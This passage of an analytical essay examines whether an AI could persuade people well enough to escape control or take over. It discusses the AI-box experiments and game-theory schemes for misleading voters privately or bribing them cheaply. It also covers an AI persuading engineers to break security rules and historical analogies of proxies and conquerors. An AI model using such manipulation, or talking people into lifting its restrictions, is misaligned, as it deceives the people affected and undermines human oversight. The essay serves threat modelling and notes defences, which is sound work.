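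Those two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had followed the ones for the AI player in both games. Under these rules, the AI player can't offer or threaten anything outside the game, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking him into typing "You are out" doesn't count, and neither does getting him to accept a gift that a real AI could use to escape, such as the blueprint for a microscopic factory.

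The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but he can be illogical, drop out of character or refuse every request. He can't stall by demanding things that a human player can't supply. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "Here it is," and both then treat the cure as real. If he wants a week to think, the game skips a week. He alone decides whether to release the AI, and he can't consult friends or a committee.

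Yudkowsky didn't intend the game to be fair. In the same email discussion, he distinguished it from ordinary role-playing, where both sides should have a chance of winning. Finding that the AI player had no chance would have been a legitimate answer to the question.

He has never published the transcripts. As Yudkowsky explained in July 2002, readers would look at whatever had worked and say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", after the password that gives full control of a computer. Later he denied having any special trick. "I just did it the hard way," he wrote in Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*

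The essay also reports three later games. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars, up to $5,000, if he could talk them into releasing him. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the next two, which left him with three wins in five games overall. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Others have since played, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage reports winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, after an earlier loss. Tuxedage had changed the rules to bar gatekeepers from browsing the web during the game or answering every message with "k". Another forum member read the log of the AI's win and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Tuxedage then lost two more games that September, and called a win for the AI "the exception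 rather than the norm".

SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, decided on reflection that it had been the wrong choice, which would have been too late with a real AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a similar defeat by another player. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a game openly, and in the top comment a reader says they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, a reaction Yudkowsky had predicted.

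### Why a role-play settles so little

If the players reported the games honestly, at least a few people who were sure they couldn't be persuaded were wrong. That matters because many people are sure of the same thing about themselves. But we can't infer from the games how often real guards would be persuaded, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The AI's wins may make persuasion look too easy. Hal Finney, who took part in the 2002 email discussion, wondered how committed the gatekeepers were and suggested that other people question them publicly before each game. A gatekeeper who gives in loses $10 and some pride, while a real guard might lose his job or put lives at risk. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had intended from the start to ignore the money. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky's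 two defeats fit that view, but five games are too few to establish a pattern.

Secrecy makes the wins harder to trust. Many of the players already took the dangers of AI seriously, so a gatekeeper might have released the AI because he wanted the public to hear that it had won. The rules forbid real-world inducements, but nobody can check the conversations. People may also be more likely to write about a surprising win than a loss.

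The AI's losses are just as hard to interpret. A gatekeeper who stands to lose $5,000 has a reason to refuse even if he is convinced that, in the story, releasing the AI would save millions of lives. A real AI could offer a real cure, and it could study him for a year beforehand, whereas Yudkowsky was a human typing for an evening.

Prisons may be a better guide to what human persuaders can do, because everyone involved has a lot at stake. Many prisoners badly want to leave and can talk to the guards every day, yet few talk their way out. However, a prisoner who wins over a guard still has to get past locked doors and other staff, while in the AI-box game one person has sole power to open the box.

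Even a small chance of escape may be too high for a security system. An AI with a 1% chance of escaping per attempt would have about a 63% chance of escaping in 100 independent attempts. It may not get 100 attempts, though, because a developer who caught it trying could shut it down after the first failure.

The original dispute is also somewhat less relevant now that developers routinely connect AI agents to the internet, because an AI that is already online doesn't need anyone to let it out of a box. It may still need a person to give it money or lift a restriction, and the argument over how easily it could persuade that person hasn't changed.

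### The case for a high ceiling

Human persuaders have limited practice. The professional canvassers who lost to an AI had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, which is a lot for a person but too few to detect small differences in technique.

Suppose one opening line gets 1% of people to agree to something and another gets 1.1%. It would take about 330,000 conversations to tell reliably which is better, or 33 careers of 10,000 conversations each. A chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day could in principle run that test in five minutes, then start testing the next line of the conversation. Each improvement might be tiny, but the AI could keep adding them.

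An AI can only learn from its attempts at persuasion if it finds out what people did afterwards. It can easily learn whether someone clicked "buy", but it will see very few engineers decide whether to lift a security restriction, and methods that work on shoppers may fail on engineers. More data doesn't always help either. In the large British study of persuasion, training models to imitate thousands of successful conversations made no detectable difference.

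An AI can also give each person far more time. A politician who wanted a private 15-minute talk with each of a million voters would need more than 28 years of nonstop conversation. An AI could run many copies of itself and finish in a day, and it could focus each conversation on whatever mattered most to that voter.

The benefit of tailoring persuasion to each person depends on how much people differ. Sceptics suspect that sorting people into about 100 types would capture most of it, and advertisers already do something similar. In political experiments, knowing a few facts about a stranger has indeed added very little persuasive power. But Burtell and Woodside expected increasingly humanlike systems to become more persuasive by forming lasting relationships with users.

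Voice and video might let an AI become more persuasive than it was in the experiments, nearly all of which used typed text. A voice can sound worried or kind, and it can interrupt. But greater realism may not help much when people know they are dealing with an AI. Some early cinema audiences reportedly crouched when a train came towards them on the screen, but far more realistic films since then haven't made audiences flee, because people know they are watching a film. Realism should matter much more when an AI impersonates someone's manager on a video call, because the employee doesn't know the caller is an AI.

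### Superhuman persuasion without tricks

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) asks readers to imagine an AI substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, China's first premier. Such an AI wouldn't need what he calls "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack a mind the way malicious code hijacks a program.

An AI could also change what people expect others to do. If each of a country's generals believes the rest support a coup, each has a reason to join, and by joining they make the belief true. The AI wouldn't have to convince any of them that the coup was a good idea.

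Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to exceed the best humans at persuasion in the near future, though he acknowledges that real-world evidence doesn't yet support this. People whose jobs depend on persuasion seem to use AI about as much as other office workers do, and much less than software engineers do. If AI already matched these professionals at many of their tasks, they would probably have adopted it faster. He also now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

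*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. An AI that was unusually good at finding actions that benefited both itself and the other person would be unusually persuasive while being entirely honest. Binder treats this as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, since deception could only add to it.

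His main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate in the 1950s. The job of Democratic leader had almost no formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. But Johnson noticed that many senators were on committees they didn't much want. He treated all 203 committee seats as tradeable, and persuaded senators to swap until more of them had what they wanted. They then owed him favours, and knew he might be less helpful if they displeased him. Many of them dealt with him even though they disliked and distrusted him.

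A computer could search for such trades far more thoroughly than a person could. With 203 seats, there are about 20,500 pairs to swap and about 2.7 million ways to rotate three. Most would be useless, and a person would never check them all. An AI working across a whole economy would have vastly more trades to search.

Searching may have been easier for Johnson, though, than learning what each senator wanted and being in a position to deliver it. An AI that starts with no money or political office has less to trade, and people may hide their real wishes from it. Binder argues that a knowledgeable AI could often solve people's problems directly, and that its reputation for doing so would attract more people. Competing AIs might limit its influence by offering better deals, but he worries that a small lead could grow as the best dealmaker gained money and information.

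*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also treats persuasion as a matter of trust rather than a salesman's pitch. People will usually benefit from trusting a capable AI, so they may not notice the few occasions when they shouldn't. This is the most convincing account of how an AI could become far more persuasive than humans, because people already trust doctors and accountants in this way. But the AI would have to be useful for years before it could exploit anyone's trust, and people could catch it during that time.

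### The case for a low ceiling

In a 2023 interview with Bryan Caplan, Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours granted that there is a limit to how much even a superintelligent machine could manipulate people, but added that nobody knows exactly where it is. Caplan then said that no ten words could make him kill himself, and Wiblin agreed.

Ten words can make people do drastic things. "The building is on fire, leave by the back stairs" will empty an office, because everyone there already wants to stay alive. Caplan's ten words would have to overturn that wish. His example therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that words are much better at changing people's beliefs about what is happening than at changing what they most want. An AI could do a great deal by changing those beliefs.

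An AI would also have more than ten words to work with. A far superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces, and sceptics think an AI limited to text has a similar handicap. It can't meet anyone in person, and the other person can close the laptop. This is a good reason to doubt what an AI could do in 500 words. But the limit is much less severe in a long relationship, because someone who reads an AI's messages for an hour every day takes in roughly five million words a year.

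The strongest reason to doubt that an AI could make people do anything it wanted is that it can reach their brains only through what they see and hear. Engineers can find small changes to an image that make a recognition program mislabel it, but this is easiest when they have a copy of the program to examine. Nobody has a copy of a human brain, and a person who has seen a thousand failed attempts will no longer react the same way. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they first had to make the neurons sensitive to light and expose the brain to shine light on it. Causing a seizure also takes much less precise control than making someone walk across a room and unlock a door.

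Hypnosis, the usual example of influence that seems to bypass the will, is a weak precedent for superhuman persuasion. There are things hypnotists can't get people to do, such as seriously harming someone. Their subjects have to be suggestible and in a setting where they expect hypnosis to work, and some may just be playing along. An AI might discover principles that hypnotists have missed, but hypnosis isn't evidence that such principles exist.

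The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are "epistemically vigilant", meaning they look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. This caution helps explain why propaganda and advertising usually have small effects. In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna infers that there may be limits to how persuadable humans are.

Vigilance protects people only if they can detect something wrong, and they mostly failed to notice false claims in the debate experiments and hidden aims in the tests of manipulative assistants. Like Beth Barnes's argument from evolution, Mercier's account is also much less reassuring about a trusted adviser, because a vigilant person ought to trust an adviser who has been right hundreds of times.

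Evolution may also have made people unusually good at persuading. For many thousands of years, people who could win allies and partners had more children, while their survival didn't depend on mathematical ability. An AI should therefore have less room to improve on humans in persuasion than in mathematics. But evolution was limited to brains that have one conversation at a time and die after a few decades. The debate experiments suggest some room for improvement, at least in typed arguments, where people can't use their faces, voices or reputations.

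The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards and punishments shape behaviour, expected advances in behavioural science to make mass control of the kind Hitler achieved widespread and dangerous. That didn't happen, because human behaviour turned out to be much harder to predict and control than he thought. AI companies have far more data than Skinner had, so his failure doesn't prove that others will fail. But people who expect AI to predict and control human behaviour need to explain why more data would make this possible when decades of research did not.

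Persuasion may also leave less room for skill than chess does. A careful child can play noughts and crosses about as well as anyone, because the game is simple. Persuasion is complicated, but so much depends on luck and circumstances that extra skill may soon stop helping. Charismatic leaders seem to have needed the right moment as well as talent, and few have repeated their success in a different society. Once salespeople have basic skill, finding the right customers and making many attempts seem to matter more than brilliance.

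This last argument partly works against the sceptics, because an AI can find far more customers and make far more attempts than any sales team could. The objections based on brains and hypnosis are convincing against the most extreme levels of persuasiveness, but they do much less to rule out a charismatic AI that works on millions of people at once.

### Stronger than any human, but not irresistible

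Tadepalli quotes forecasts by Sam Altman and Elon Musk that are easy to confuse. Altman predicted "superhuman persuasion", which only requires an AI to be more persuasive than people. Musk predicted that many people would be "one-shotted", gaming slang for being beaten with a single blow, which sounds close to irresistible persuasion. The AI that beat the champion debaters fits Altman's description, but its average effect was too modest to fit Musk's.

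The takeover scenario may need only the weaker ability. Suppose an AI needs only one of many engineers to break a security rule. It asks them one at a time, and each engineer who refuses has a 30% chance of reporting it, which ends the attempt. The table gives the AI's chance of persuading an engineer before anyone reports it. The last column gives its chance of success if it instead needs two particular people and can try each only once.

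| Share of engineers who agree when asked | Chance of winning one before anyone reports it | Chance of winning two particular people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a very good human persuader) | 15% | 0.25% |
| 15% | 37% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 77% | 25% |
| 100% (irresistible) | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the distinction matters. An AI that 85% of people refuse would still persuade people three times as often as the human, and it would succeed more than a third of the time if persuading any one of the engineers were enough. Requiring two particular people to agree would stop it about 98% of the time, but it would not stop an irresistible AI.

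The last column also assumes that the two people decide independently. If the first vouches for the AI, the second may be much easier to persuade, but if they compare notes, they may notice that it told them different things. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game that would have tested this, in which the AI could approach several gatekeepers in secret and they could report the conversations to each other. He didn't have time to run it himself and left it to anyone who wanted to try.

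## What does an AI gain by dealing with people separately?

An AI that deals with people separately could win a group's approval more often than one that addresses them together, and it might buy a group's decision for almost nothing. Economists have proved both results for persuaders in general. Neither result requires unusual charm or cunning, and both hold in models where people are perfectly rational and know what the persuader is trying to do. But the proofs depend on strong assumptions, and much of the advantage can disappear when people compare what they have heard.

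These results bear mainly on the scenario's fourth premise, that the AI's separate successes add up to power. A council or an electorate can make decisions that none of its members could make alone, so an AI that wins a majority vote through private conversations gains power that no single member could give it.

### One message for everyone

Suppose a city council asks an AI to study proposals for handing city services over to AI systems. Everyone knows that only 30% of such proposals are good for the city. The members approve a proposal if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good, so without advice they would reject every proposal. The AI wants all of them to pass.

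If the AI always reported the truth, the council would approve 30% of the proposals. The AI can get more approved by announcing a rule and sticking to it. Under this rule, it recommends every good proposal and three-sevenths of the bad ones, chosen at random. Out of 1,000 proposals, it recommends all 300 good ones and 300 of the 700 bad ones. A recommended proposal then has a 50% chance of being good, so the council approves all 600. No other rule for public reports would get more approved, because at least half of what the council approves has to be good and there are only 300 good proposals.

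In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work through the same numbers with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must report whatever they reveal. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. She does so even though she reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

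The prosecutor can't raise the judge's belief in guilt on average. Her belief starts at 30%, and afterwards it is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, which still averages 30%. He gains because he loses no convictions when her belief falls to zero, since she would have acquitted those four defendants anyway.

The council gains nothing from the AI's advice. If it rejected all 1,000 proposals, it would be right about 700 of them. If it follows the AI, it is also right about 700, made up of the 300 good proposals and the 400 bad ones that the AI advises against.

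The hardest assumption for an AI to meet is commitment, meaning that the persuader fixes the rule in advance and can't hide or distort a result afterwards. Without that restriction, the AI would be tempted to recommend all 1,000 proposals, and a rational council would ignore it. An AI adviser has no equivalent of the law that binds the prosecutor. A long track record might partly make up for this, because if the council can check later how the recommended proposals turned out, the AI has a reason to keep at least half of them good. A council that trusts the AI without checking is worse off, because the AI can get everything approved.

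### A different message for each voter

Now suppose the council has three members and needs two yes votes, and the AI reports to each member privately. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) shows that a persuader in this position can succeed 75% of the time.

The AI still recommends every good proposal to all three members. When it tries to get a bad proposal passed, it recommends the proposal to two members, chosen at random, and advises the third against it. It advises all three against the remaining bad proposals.

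Out of 1,000 proposals, 300 are good, and the AI sends 900 yes messages about them. A member will follow a yes message if at least half of the ones she receives are about good proposals, so the AI can send another 900 about bad ones. Recommending a bad proposal publicly uses three of these messages, so 300 bad proposals pass. Recommending it privately uses only two, so 450 pass. Adding the 300 good proposals brings the total with private messages to 750, or 75%.

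To achieve this, the AI has to coordinate its private messages. Suppose it instead decided separately for each member whether to send a misleading yes, with the same three-sevenths chance each time. Some bad proposals would get three yes votes, one more than necessary, and others would get only one and fail. Overall, 58% of proposals would pass, slightly fewer than with a public report. In a large electorate the figure would fall towards 30%, because only about 43% of voters would get a yes message about a bad proposal. Coordinating messages is easier for one system holding a thousand conversations than for a thousand canvassers.

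The same counting works for groups of any size. If there are *n* voters and the proposal needs *k* yes votes, then

chance of success = 0.3 × (*n* + *k*) / *k*, up to a maximum of 100%

With a simple majority in a large electorate, *k* is about half of *n*, so the chance approaches 90%. If voters initially thought that slightly more than a third of the proposals were good, instead of 30%, the AI could get every proposal passed.

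The table compares one public message with private messages. The last column covers voters who consider when their own vote would matter, which weakens the AI's scheme.

| Voters | Yes votes required | One public message | Private messages, taken at face value | Private messages, voters who think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
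| 101 | 51 | 60% | 89% | 88% |

Private messages help most when the AI needs agreement from only a few of the people it talks to. If any one of three people can approve a request, the AI can mislead a different one each time and always succeed. If all three have to agree, it must mislead them all at once, and private messages work no better than a public one.

### When voters compare notes or think ahead

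The scheme fails if the members show each other their messages. The AI sends a no message only when a proposal is bad, so anyone who gets one knows for certain that the proposal is bad. With three members, one of them always gets a no message when the AI tries to push a bad proposal through. If that member shows it to the others, only the 30% of proposals that are good will pass.

In an electorate of 101, the AI would say yes to 51 people and no to 50. A voter with a yes message who asked one other voter at random would have a 50% chance of discovering the trick. If she asked five, the chance would be about 97%. People might not warn each other, but in the model they have a strong reason to.

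Comparing messages with only a few people protects them less if the AI knows who talks to whom, because it can send friends the same message so that they find nothing suspicious. In *Persuading Communicating Voters*, Kerman and Tenev (2022) studied voters who see only their direct neighbours' messages, and found that sharing messages this way often doesn't reduce the persuader's success at all. Adding connections can even help the persuader, according to *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* by Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi. An AI that handles people's messages and calendars might know these connections better than the people themselves.

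Members could also defeat the three-person scheme without talking to anyone. Suppose a member gets a yes message. If the proposal is good, the other two members have also received a yes, so it will pass whatever she does. If it is bad, only one other member has received a yes, so her vote decides. Her vote matters only when the proposal is bad, so she should vote no. Economists call this the swing voter's curse, and the scheme fails if every member reasons this way.

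The AI can repair the scheme by saying yes to one more voter than it needs, so that no single vote decides the outcome. With three voters, it has to say yes to all of them, which lowers its success rate back to 60%. With 101 voters, it has to mislead 52 people instead of 51, which lowers the rate by only about one percentage point.

But the repair is fragile, because it relies on voters having no reason to disobey when they can't affect the outcome. If the proposal is bad, a single mistaken no vote among the 52 makes each of the other votes decisive, whereas a good proposal would need 50 such mistakes before anyone's vote mattered. A voter who allows for occasional mistakes should therefore still vote no. Few real voters probably reason like this, so voters talking to each other would be a bigger threat to the AI.

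A cleverer scheme can work on voters who do reason like this, if they differ from one another. *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) gives the example of a university department voting on whether to hire a candidate, where some professors need much more evidence than others. A public message strong enough to win the last vote required is stronger than the more easily persuaded professors need. With private messages, the persuader can use some of that surplus on a few professors who are harder to persuade.

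To get around the swing voter's curse, the persuader also has to let some good candidates win by a bare majority. Casting the deciding vote is then no longer a sure sign that the candidate is bad. Each professor belongs to several possible majorities and can't tell from her own message which one has formed.

The advantage also holds when some people lose more than others by voting yes. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) found that the best private scheme relies more on those who lose less when the proposal is bad. But the paper's 2018 version proves that the persuader can't be certain of success unless at least one voter would have approved the proposal alone, without any persuasion.

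When each person's choice affects only that person, nobody has to consider whether their vote will be decisive. In *Private Bayesian persuasion*, Arieli and Babichenko (2019) study a sender who privately persuades people to adopt a product under that condition. An employee deciding whether to install a program on her own computer is in roughly the same position. Even perfectly rational people can then take their messages at face value, so the AI's higher success rates apply. An AI that needed all three employees to install a program would mislead them on the same occasions, while one that needed access to any single computer would mislead different employees on different occasions.

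### Bribes that cost almost nothing

An AI could also buy votes separately. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) proves that an outsider can sometimes get a group to vote against its own interests at almost no cost, by promising to pay extra for a vote that decides the outcome.

Suppose 101 people are voting on a measure that would cost each of them $10. A briber privately promises each person $11 for a yes vote that decides the outcome, and one cent for a yes vote that doesn't. The table gives one voter's gain or loss.

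| How many of the other 100 vote yes | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50, so the measure fails anyway | $0 | +$0.01 |
| Exactly 50, so her vote decides | $0 | +$1 |
| More than 50, so the measure passes anyway | −$10 | −$9.99 |

She does better by voting yes in every row, and so does everyone else, so the measure passes by 101 votes to none. No single vote decided the outcome, so the briber owes each person only a cent, or $1.01 in total. Together, the voters have lost $1,010. One person deciding alone would have demanded at least $10, so in this case the group is cheaper to bribe than one of its members.

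These voters could all promise each other to vote no, but each would still do better by breaking the promise. To make the promises hold, they would need a binding contract that punished anyone who voted yes.

Dal Bó makes three main assumptions. The briber can see how everyone voted and base each payment on the whole result. The voters care about the outcome and the money, but not about how they themselves vote. They can talk, but can't make binding contracts with one another. The voters also have to believe that the briber will pay. If exactly 51 people voted yes, each of them would have cast a deciding vote, and the briber would owe $561. An AI without money would struggle to make that promise believable, even though it expects to pay about a dollar. A threat against anyone who cast the deciding no vote would have the same structure and wouldn't require money, but it would still have to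 be believable.

The price rises quickly when the assumptions fail. If the ballot is secret, the briber can only reward people when the measure passes, and has to offer a majority of them enough to cover their losses, about $510 in total. If the measure needs a unanimous vote, every yes vote decides the outcome and the briber has to pay about $1,010. If voting yes costs each person $5 in shame or lost support, the briber has to cover that cost for at least 52 people, or about $260.

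That last assumption is the least realistic. Many people would refuse to sell a vote for a cent, and taking a bribe is usually a crime. Dal Bó explains some institutions as defences against cheap bribery. A secret ballot protects ordinary elections. In a legislature, public votes can protect against bribery if members fear punishment from well-informed constituents. Political parties can also help, because they discipline members who break a deal.

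Dal Bó also suggests that cheap bribery could help explain why some interest groups in the United States receive political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spend. But groups may receive many of those benefits for other reasons, such as the jobs they provide in a politician's district.

A more plausible lesson for an AI is that people sell their votes for less when they think the outcome is already settled. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* makes this point about the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa. Testimony suggests that he tried to convince jurors he had already bought the others. An AI in separate conversations could tell each person that it had already bought the others, whether or not that was true, and none of them could easily check.

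*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports more mixed results from a laboratory experiment in which participants played a seller and its customers. The seller offered contracts that would keep a rival out of the market, and the customers as a group did better if they refused. When the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, letting the customers talk to each other made the rival harder to exclude and the seller's offers more generous. When the seller could offer different terms to different customers, letting them talk made exclusion more likely, and the seller tried to divide them more often.

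Landeo and Spier also found that secret offers weakened the seller. A customer who can't see that others have already accepted has less reason to think resistance is hopeless. So secrecy, which protects the voting scheme from discovery, may hinder an AI that wants people to give up because others already have.

### The broker in the middle

Binder's argument about market making applies even without secret bribes, misleading messages or a vote. In finance, a market maker stands ready to buy and sell shares. A seller doesn't have to wait for another buyer, because the market maker buys the shares and later sells them to someone else. It earns the difference between the two prices, and both customers are better off.

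An AI can also arrange exchanges of favours. On its own, it may have little that a particular person wants, but it can find someone else who does. Suppose a laboratory has spare computers at weekends and needs a translator, while a small company needs computing time and employs a translator with free hours. The AI can arrange the exchange and ask both for access to their files in return. The more people it deals with, the more exchanges like this it can find.

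Lyndon Johnson built his power in the Senate by dealing with senators separately, and committee seats were only part of it. He learned which senators needed campaign money, which needed a bill to pass, and which only needed their voters to see them support it. A senator in the last group might not mind if the bill failed, so Johnson could offer its defeat to another senator who wanted it to fail. He traded votes for other votes, money and help with local projects.

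Johnson could do this because he dealt with everyone, while each senator knew mostly his own business. If the senators could easily have found these trades among themselves, they would have needed him less. An AI that talks privately with millions of people would have the same kind of advantage, but it would also have to make sure that strangers kept their bargains, which was easier among a hundred senators who saw each other every week.

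An exchange can be hard to find but easy to accept once someone proposes it. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) proves that the same is true of persuasive arguments. In its model, a persuader chooses which facts to reveal in order to raise someone's belief above a given level. With 30 facts there are more than a billion possible selections, and each fact can change the meaning of the others. Checking whether a selection works is quick, but no known method can always quickly find one that does.

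The result gives a reason to expect more persuasion as computing gets cheaper, but the problem doesn't become easy just because an AI is solving it. The result also describes the hardest cases, and often anyone can pick a few convenient facts. The listener in this model doesn't ask what the persuader has left out, whereas the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows how the prosecutor chose the evidence.

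Binder's more worrying point is that each deal can benefit the person who accepts it, while all the deals together leave everyone worse off. Suppose an AI offers each of a million people a deal worth $100. If they all accept, it becomes powerful enough to cost each of them $1,000. One person's acceptance adds a millionth of that power, which costs her a tenth of a cent. By refusing, she would give up $100 to save a tenth of a cent, so she accepts. Everyone else does too, and each ends up $900 worse off.

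This is a collective-action problem, like overfishing. Unlike with the misleading messages, comparing notes wouldn't solve it. If the million people showed each other their deals, they would find that the AI had treated each of them well. They would need some way to refuse together, such as a law limiting what an AI may own or broker.

Each person's calculation also depends on the AI gaining power gradually as it makes more deals. Someone whose cooperation would give the AI most of its power has a much better reason to refuse.

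Competition could weaken the broker, because market makers that compete for customers have to accept smaller profits. Binder suggests that if competing AIs made offers too complicated for a person to judge, the person might use a "guardian-angel AI" to compare them and negotiate. But this protection would fade if one AI's small lead kept growing, as he fears.

Competition also matters in Dal Bó's model, where a briber can no longer buy votes for almost nothing once it has a rival. But even a small entry cost can keep rivals out, because they know that competing would raise the price of every vote.

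## Would winning over a few key people be enough?

Winning over a few key people could give an AI great influence, but probably not lasting control as long as those people need many others to carry out their orders. A president depends on ministers, soldiers and tax collectors, and the head of an AI company depends on engineers and investors. The people they depend on can refuse to cooperate, but their refusal matters much less if AI can do their work.

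### The case for backing a few people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* starts from the power of twentieth-century dictators. They had to bargain with generals and party officials, but they could still order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI that planned to eventually do without people would need about that much power for long enough to get its own infrastructure built. AI surveillance could also help a future dictator check that subordinates were obeying.

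The essay argues that dictators didn't get their power by luck alone. Most were unusually open about wanting it, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. The essay describes Bonaparte as more of an opportunist. An AI could wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did, or help cause one. It might not have to wait long, since AI itself could put many people out of work.

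The AI would also need recruits. Adults are hard to convert to a religion because they already have beliefs, but according to the essay, an AI that answered prayers like a god would probably convert them much more easily. If adults still proved too difficult, an AI could start with children, though they would take decades to reach positions of power.

One commenter on the essay imagines a small team of talented admirers, which may be more realistic than a mass following. Another asks what such an AI would do with its power if it still needed people to run the economy. A third replies that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once the robots could replace people.

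### Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte

Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte all sought power and got it, but none of them could have planned when they would get it. In January 1917 Lenin, in exile in Switzerland, told an audience that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, but he was in power by November. Hitler went to prison for a failed coup in 1923, and his party won only 2.6% of the vote in 1928, before the Depression. Bonaparte's coup of 1799 nearly collapsed when members of parliament shouted him down, and his brother and a column of soldiers rescued it.

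Hitler's rise also shows how much a few people can matter. In January 1933 a small circle around the former chancellor Franz von Papen persuaded President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. But Hitler already led a mass movement that had won a third of the vote two months earlier. Persuading Hindenburg to appoint someone without a following would have achieved much less.

People remember the plotters who succeeded far better than those who failed, so famous dictators make seizing power look easier than it is. Suppose a region of a billion people produces ten dictators in a generation, and 10,000 of its people are as ambitious and ruthless as Lenin. If five of the dictators come from that group, its members are about 100,000 times as likely as anyone else to become dictators, but each has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so.

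An AI that backed 100 such people without improving their odds would have about a 5% chance that at least one succeeded. If its help raised each person's chance to 1 in 100, that would rise to 63%. But backing more people is harder to hide. If each of the 100 had a 2% chance of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. People who didn't know they were working for an AI would have less to expose.

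Sceptics point out that leaders rarely repeat their success in a different society. Bonaparte's return from exile in 1815 is the closest to a counterexample. He escaped with about 1,000 men and was back in Paris within three weeks, and the soldiers the king sent to stop him changed sides. But he was in the same country, many of those soldiers had served under him before, and he lasted only about 100 days. Few leaders get to try in a second country, though, so the lack of examples is weak evidence about an AI that could try in many countries at once.

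### Proxies who stop obeying

A proxy who gains power may no longer need whoever helped him. The politician Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès planned the French coup of 1799 and recruited Bonaparte to supply the soldiers, then lost power to him within weeks. Similarly, Franz von Papen expected to control Hitler but failed to.

During the First World War, Germany's government in effect used several proxies against its enemies. It backed Irish and Indian rebels, whose plans failed. In April 1917 it also let Lenin cross Germany by train, because he wanted to take Russia out of the war. Within a year he had seized power and made peace on terms very favourable to Germany, so one success made up for the failures. But his government then encouraged revolution in Germany, which expelled the Soviet diplomats in November 1918.

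The sponsors and proxies in these cases were human, and an AI sponsor might be better at keeping control of its proxy. It could know a secret that would ruin him, or do work he couldn't get done any other way. A dictator would find it much harder to discard an AI that ran his surveillance and wrote his orders than Bonaparte found it to discard Sieyès.

### Conquerors with a few hundred men

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses the historical cases of Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean to challenge the assumption that a group can take over only if it starts with more power than everyone else combined. He later read more of the history, but it didn't change his overall opinion.

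Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook, puts Cortés's force in 1519 at 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had captured strategic ports that gave Portugal great power over trade in the Indian Ocean.

Critics reply that disease accounts for much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán, the Mexica (Aztec) capital, and badly weakened the Mexica army before Cortés captured the city in 1521. Disease didn't help Afonso, but he took trading ports rather than whole civilisations.

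Cortés also won over many thousands of native allies by negotiating with groups that resented Mexica rule. This part of his story most resembles the takeover scenario, because an AI could also look for groups that already wanted to bring down a government and help them cooperate. The rest of the evidence is about armed men, so it is less relevant to what an AI could do with words.

### When holding the ruler isn't enough

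For several months Cortés had another advantage that an AI might want, control of the head of government. He took the Mexica ruler Moctezuma hostage in November 1519 and tried to govern through him. But by the following summer the Mexica had stopped obeying Moctezuma. They chose a new ruler and drove the Spaniards out of the city, and Cortés had to return with an army to take it.

Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian holy man, gained influence without force. Tsar Nicholas II and his wife Alexandra trusted him largely because he seemed to relieve their son's haemophilia. After Nicholas left to command the army in 1915, Alexandra passed on to him Rasputin's views about whom to appoint as ministers. Historians disagree about how much difference Rasputin made, and the tsar had ignored his warning against going to war in 1914.

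But Russia's elite believed that Rasputin controlled the government, and that was enough to make him enemies. In December 1916 a group that included a prince, a grand duke and a member of parliament murdered him. Less than three months later Nicholas abdicated after his generals advised him to, so even complete control over him would have been worth little by then.

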